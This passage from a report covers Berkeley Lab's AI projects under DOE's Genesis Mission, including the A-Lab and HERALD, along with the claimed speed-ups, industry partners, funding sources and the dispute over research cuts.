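Shreyas Cholia's group is developing the Data Science Agent Toolkit, which uses AI agents to check whether a dataset is AI-ready and to convert raw data that are not. An agent cannot recover details that a scientist never recorded, so the Lab also provides "data detectives", researchers who find and describe useful sources of data. Berkeley Lab's detectives concentrate on biology, materials and applied energy.

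Wild leads work on the second tool, the Genesis Mission Proving Ground, which will test AI models and agents and track their progress. Its measures include robustness, which is roughly whether a system still works when conditions change, and several kinds of scientific validity. The Proving Ground overlaps with FASST's pillar on trustworthy AI.

### The Phase I projects

In July 2026 DOE chose nearly 300 projects from its open competition, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). Berkeley Lab leads 13 Phase I projects:

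| Field | Projects |
|---|---|
| Materials and manufacturing | AI agents for the robotic A-Lab; alloys for extreme environments; quantum and light-sensitive materials; AI that helps manufacturers run DOE's simulation software on commercial clouds |
| Water and weather | Rain and snow forecasts for hydropower; surface water and groundwater in the Upper Colorado River Basin; water supplies for power plants |
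| Underground resources | Extraction of critical minerals; maps of fractures at The Geysers geothermal field in California |
| Nuclear fission and waste | HERALD, for reviewing old nuclear documents; design of waste repositories; geological models for choosing waste sites |
| Fusion | Digital twins that warn of damage to superconducting magnets |

The Lab expects to be a partner on 32 more projects. The Department of Energy's *2026 Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) includes one such project, in which Caroline Ajo-Franklin of Rice University leads research on how small mutations change what a protein does.

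The A-Lab project builds on a laboratory at Berkeley where robots make and test new materials. A team of AI agents will read the scientific literature, run simulations and study earlier results, then suggest a material and have the robots try to make it. Berkeley Lab says the system "could accelerate scientific reasoning and discovery by 100-fold", but the project has only just begun.

To find materials 100 times faster, the agents would have to choose much better experiments as well as plan them faster, so that the robots needed to run far fewer. Suppose a scientist takes a day to plan an experiment and the robots take another day to heat the ingredients and examine the product. Planning 100 times faster would cut the total only from two days to about one. The team could test whether the agents choose better experiments by counting how many the agents and an existing method each need to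 reach the same material.

HERALD will use software to screen government documents for sensitive details. The US government holds millions of old papers that could help companies develop nuclear power, but experts have to check each one before release. The software will scan text and engineering diagrams, flag possible problems and link each problem to the security rule it may break. The experts will then review the document.

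Releasing the wrong document could do lasting harm, because the government cannot recall it once other people have copies. Some nuclear research is useful for both power and weapons. For example, a method of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel could help a company recycle fuel or help a country build a bomb. Wrongly withholding a document is usually less serious, because a reviewer can reconsider it later, although a company loses time.

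The experts' review guards against false alarms, but it will not catch sensitive passages that the software misses unless the experts also read what it did not flag. If 10,000 of a million documents were too sensitive to release, software that flagged 99% of those would still miss 100. If the experts read only the flagged documents, the government would release all 100. The experts could estimate the number of misses by reading a random sample of the unflagged documents, but the sample would have to be large to find such rare mistakes.

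The team will try the software on published scientific papers before using it on secure archives. This is a safe way to start, and the team can measure how often the software raises false alarms or cites the wrong rule. But published papers should not contain secrets, so they are a poor test of how many secrets the software would miss. To measure that, the team would need documents in which experts have already marked the sensitive passages.

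### Measured speed-ups and forecasts

Several of the claims about these projects involve a factor of 100, but they refer to different things and rest on different evidence.

| Claim | Reported by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing an undulator scan, about 100 times faster | Hellert and colleagues | One task, compared with an estimate of the time by hand |
| Specific accelerator tasks, 100 times faster | Fermilab | MOAT's first demonstration of Osprey to DOE |
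| Operators' queries, more than 100 times faster | Department of Energy | Forecast for when Osprey is fully deployed |
| Labelling a grapevine scan, from a month to 15 minutes | Meta | Compared with experts' manual work, with no accuracy figure |
| Discovering materials, 100 times faster | Berkeley Lab | Goal of a new project |
| Analysing weather data, from months to hours | Berkeley Lab | Goal of a new project |
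| Designing a nuclear waste repository, from years to weeks | Berkeley Lab | Goal of a new project |

Berkeley Lab (2026) reported that scientists can process large datasets from the Advanced Light Source 100 times faster by sending them to NERSC. That speedup came from connecting the light source to a supercomputer and is separate from the gains described above. SYNAPS-I benefits from the same connection, so a fair measure of what its AI adds would compare it with other segmentation methods on the same computers.

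All the reports of actual rather than forecast gains come from organisations that built or supplied the AI or belong to the projects. These organisations know the systems best but have an interest in the results. A stronger test of Osprey would give operators at several facilities the same tasks, some with the assistant and some without, and count the time they spent checking the assistant's programs and recovering from its failures. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends judging such systems by the quality and reproducibility of the scientific decisions they support, as well as by speed.

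The Phase I teams will have to do some of this work. According to Berkeley Lab, they must rigorously evaluate whether their methods speed up discovery or improve predictions and experiments. The A-Lab and HERALD teams could start by recording how long the work takes and how many mistakes people make now, before the AI changes either.

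## Industry partners and funding

At least eleven outside organisations have a role in Berkeley Lab's Genesis work. Three supply equipment, and most do research with the Lab or plan to. Meta has contributed mainly by publishing models that the Lab's scientists could download.

| Organisation | Role | Type of tie |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | Builds Doudna and Cech | Purchase |
| NVIDIA | Makes Doudna's processors | Purchase |
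| VAST Data | Supplies Cech's storage | Purchase |
| AMD, Kitware, NVIDIA, Nusano, RadiaSoft, xLight | Technical partners in MOAT | Research partnership, form of agreement unconfirmed |
| TeselaGen, FutureHouse | Possible partners in OPAL | Stated intention |
| Meta | Publishes the image models that SYNAPS-I adapted | Public download |

Dell has made the firmest commitment, because its contract obliges it to deliver a machine. The six companies in MOAT have varied interests. AMD and NVIDIA make chips, while Kitware and RadiaSoft write scientific software. Nusano builds accelerators to make medical isotopes, and xLight builds them to make light for printing microchips, so both might use the project's tools. NVIDIA is both a supplier and a research partner, and it gains if laboratories adopt software that runs well on its processors. Berkeley Lab wants MOAT's tools to work on any platform,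 and including AMD, NVIDIA's rival, may help.

Berkeley Lab calls the six companies "industrial partners" but does not name the type of agreement. National laboratories often use a cooperative research and development agreement. Under such an agreement, the laboratory contributes staff, equipment or expertise but cannot pay the company. The company can contribute the same things as well as money, and the agreement sets out who owns the results. Until the terms are known, it is hard to tell whether RadiaSoft, for example, could sell software it wrote with the MOAT team.

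When the mission began, the Lab described OPAL's work with TeselaGen and FutureHouse as "planned collaborations". TeselaGen sells software for designing DNA, and FutureHouse is a nonprofit that builds AI agents for research. Neither collaboration is confirmed to have started. SYNAPS-I needed no collaboration with Meta to use the company's models, which are public.

### The consortium and its $800 million

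On 18 December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and NVIDIA. According to IFP, these were memorandums of understanding, which record what the two sides intend to do and usually oblige neither to pay for it.

The Genesis Mission Consortium followed in February 2026, as MeriTalk reported. DOE expects members to contribute computing, AI models or expertise in return for access to its data, staff and facilities. By July the members were all 17 national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropies. More than 340 institutions are taking part in DOE's first research projects, a figure that *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) gives as the consortium's membership.

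The Department of Energy (2026) announced on 22 July that consortium members had committed more than $800 million. It listed direct funding, computing, credits, access to models, expertise and research partnerships among the contributions. It did not give an amount for each, so the cash share is unknown.

Google's $40 million pledge consists entirely of AI tokens and cloud credits, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). (AI companies charge for their models by the token.) Microsoft pledged $60 million, made up of $40 million in credits for its Azure cloud and AI services over three years and $20 million in engineering and other support. If DOE counted both pledges in the $800 million, they make up about an eighth of it.

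A Berkeley Lab team could use Google's cloud credits to run a model on Google's computers, but not to pay a graduate student or buy a furnace for the A-Lab. Companies tend to value credits at the prices they charge customers, so $40 million in credits probably costs Google less than that to provide. Scientists may also come to rely on a service that their laboratory has to pay for when the credits run out.

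By late November, industry had committed $2.5 billion and the consortium had about 70 participating organisations, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The $2.5 billion covers the whole mission, so it may include pledges from outside the consortium. Wilkinson describes it as computing, access to models, tokens "and more", so it is unclear how much is cash.

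Berkeley Lab should receive some of this help. The Lab belongs to the consortium, and DOE promised the winners of its first competition access to industry partners' models and software. That promise would cover the Lab's 13 Phase I teams. How much help has arrived is unconfirmed. Doudna does not depend on these pledges, because DOE announced the contract with Dell more than eight months before the consortium started.

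### The order's rules for companies

Section 5(c) of the executive order requires the Secretary of Energy to write the rules for working with companies, but it specifies little of what the rules must contain. The partnerships must protect federal research and "maximize public benefit", and DOE must produce standard agreements for joint research, data use and model sharing.

The order requires clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercial use of intellectual property, including discoveries from AI-directed experiments, but does not specify their terms. If an AI agent running on a company's model used Materials Project data to suggest a new battery material, and the A-Lab's robots made it, both the company and the University of California, which manages the Lab, might want rights to the material. US patent law also requires a human inventor, so anyone seeking a patent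 would have to show that a person contributed enough to qualify.

Under the order, outside collaborators must follow "uniform and stringent" procedures for data access and cybersecurity, and comply with laws on classified information, privacy and exports. The order does not settle whether a company may train a commercial model on federal data, or whether it would have to share that model with DOE in return. The standard agreements could answer both questions, or DOE could negotiate terms case by case.

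DOE also has to apply "the highest standards" when vetting everyone who seeks access to the platform. The order does not define these standards or limit how long the checks can take. This could matter a good deal at Berkeley Lab, where researchers from around the world use the facilities. A visiting scientist with a few days booked on an X-ray instrument could lose the chance to use the platform if approval came a week late.

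Section 5(c) of the order sets no deadlines, unlike the parts on computing and data, and it is unconfirmed whether DOE has since issued the policies it calls for. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company that wants to protect its trade secrets has to rely on other laws and its own contract.

IFP suggests building systems that show each user only part of a dataset or model, so that a company and a laboratory can work together without exposing everything they hold. It also wants DOE to employ full-time staff who know the available legal agreements well. IFP is concerned that the public could get a poor deal if DOE gives companies money, data and expertise but its own scientists learn little from those companies.

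### Where the public money comes from

Genesis has no single budget. DOE has paid for most of it with money Congress had already given the department for research, and some of the larger funding totals depend on future budgets.

| Date | Amount | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $320 million in first awards | 2025 tax law and existing DOE funds |
| March 2026 | $293 million offered in the first competition | Mostly existing DOE funds |
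| July 2026 | Over $250 million for research awards | DOE's budget |
| July 2026 | Over $5 billion from federal agencies | Agencies' budgets, including future years |
| October 2026 | $159 million for 12 Phase II awards | DOE's Office of Science |
| 2027 request | $1.2 billion for an AI and quantum office | Unspent hydrogen funds, if Congress had agreed |

Adding these amounts together would overstate the total, because they include the competition's awards twice, once as money offered and once as money awarded, and the $5 billion may include DOE's own spending.

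The clearest new money came from the July 2025 tax law. According to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025), the law gave DOE $150 million for scientific AI, mainly to prepare data, and gave the department's nuclear weapons agency another $115 million. Even if DOE had put all $265 million into the December awards, it would have needed $55 million from elsewhere, or $170 million if it had used only the $150 million. IFP found that most Genesis funding came from DOE's regular annual appropriations or from the discretionary funds that laboratories set aside for their own research ideas.

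The December awards included $30 million for ModCon and $40 million for the American Science Cloud. As Zhang noted, some of the rest went to work that DOE had planned before Genesis existed, because DOE had opened some of the calls for proposals in 2024. Two of the awards that Berkeley Lab lists under Genesis came from a call whose number dates it to that year. One is for AI that adjusts lasers and accelerators as they run, and the other is for sensor networks that keep working when parts fail.

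The competition offered Phase I awards of $500,000 to $750,000 and Phase II awards of $6 million to $15 million over three years, according to Liu (2026), in *Trump’s $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds*. DOE received more than 5,000 applications and chose 278 in July, or about one in 18. The largest award, $60 million for a nuclear energy project, was four times the advertised maximum for Phase II. In October, DOE added 12 Phase II awards, averaging about $13 million each, and six Phase I awards. If the July funding total did not already include the Phase II money, DOE's awards came to more than $400 million, well above its original offer.

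Selection does not guarantee funding. The Department of Energy (DOE) warned in July that it could still cancel a selection while negotiating the terms. An undated Berkeley Lab page lists the Lab as a partner on 39 projects led by others, subject to final funding agreements between DOE and the lead organisations. Phase I teams can apply for the larger awards until 17 December 2026, according to *The Genesis Mission*, a New Jersey Institute of Technology page for applicants.

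Berkeley Lab's total share is unconfirmed. Berkeley Lab (2026) announced its 13 Phase I projects without dollar amounts. At the advertised award sizes, those projects would receive roughly $6.5 million to $9.75 million, and MOAT-Core, a Phase II project, would add $6 million to $15 million, for a total of $12.5 million to $24.75 million. Part of that would go to other institutions, since MOAT-Core alone has 16. The estimate leaves out the December 2025 awards, projects led by others, and the cost of running NERSC and ESnet.

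Kratsios gave the largest figure, $5 billion across many agencies, at the July summit, according to *Trump administration steers $5B toward AI research* (Dahlkamp, 2026). The Defense Department expected to commit over $200 million from its 2026 budget and over $1.3 billion from 2027, while NASA estimated over $100 million across several years. Congress had not yet passed the 2027 budget at the time of the announcement, so the $1.3 billion was a plan. Whether any of the other agencies' money will reach Berkeley Lab is unconfirmed.

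For 2027, the White House requested $1.2 billion for DOE's new Office of AI and Quantum. According to Zhang (2026), in *DOE Proposes Boosts for Supercomputers, Cuts to Research*, the money would mainly support three AI supercomputers at Oak Ridge and Argonne, and none at Berkeley Lab. The White House proposed taking the money from hydrogen projects that Congress funded under Biden.

Both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft from November would instead allow up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three DOE offices, close to the $455 million that Biden had requested for FASST. This is only a ceiling, so the offices may not get any extra money. Congress has until 11 December to agree on a budget or extend the stopgap law that funds DOE at 2026 levels.

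Gil also wants Congress to write the mission into law, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*. A later president could revoke the executive order, which is a risk for a programme meant to take ten years.

### The dispute over cost

In March 2026 DOE said it would merge its divisions for high-energy physics and nuclear physics. All the physicists who spoke to ScienceInsider about the merger expected DOE to squeeze their programmes to help pay for Genesis, according to an excerpt of the story on Democratic Underground, a discussion forum.

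That was a prediction, and firm figures are harder to find. Granted AI's *The DOE's AI Pivot Is Starving Traditional Research*, a company blog post, says that DOE cut nuclear physics grants by 18% and redirected a further 10% to Genesis. It estimates that one in three researchers whose grants expire in 2026 will not get them renewed. These figures are unconfirmed, but a modest cut can have this effect because most of a year's grant money is already committed to projects in progress, so renewals absorb the loss.

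In a November interview with Zhang, Gil disputed reports that research funds had been diverted. He told Wilkinson the same month that the mission was "limited by funding" and could not reach its intended scale without Congress. New appropriations would let DOE expand Genesis without taking money from other research.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as diversion. Berkeley Lab's AI Universe project, for example, has Genesis funding to combine data from several sky surveys for research on dark matter and dark energy. DOE could reasonably count that as both cosmology and AI. A nuclear physicist whose experiment has no use for AI cannot benefit in the same way. DOE could help settle the disagreement by publishing what each division spent on grants without an AI component before and after the mission began.

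Other critics accept the mission's aims but object to cuts elsewhere. The 2027 request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion. Asad Ramzanali, a White House science official under Biden, told Liu that Genesis could not replace the foundation, which supports basic research in many more fields. Representative Deborah Ross, a Democrat, made a similar argument about DOE at a House hearing in December 2025, citing cancelled grants and the firing of scientists.

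House Democrats also worried that the mission would raise energy costs and put private data at risk, MeriTalk reported that month. The order requires compliance with privacy law but does not address electricity prices. Privacy became a more practical concern in July 2026, when the mission took on research into the causes of chronic disease, using health department data.

It is unconfirmed whether Berkeley Lab has lost any programmes or staff because of Genesis. The 2027 budget request would cut DOE's biological and environmental research, which helps fund OPAL, by 54%, and Basic Energy Sciences, which funds the Lab's Advanced Light Source, by 20%. The computing division that pays for NERSC and ESnet would lose only 1%. None of these cuts can take effect while the stopgap law keeps the laboratories at 2026 funding levels.
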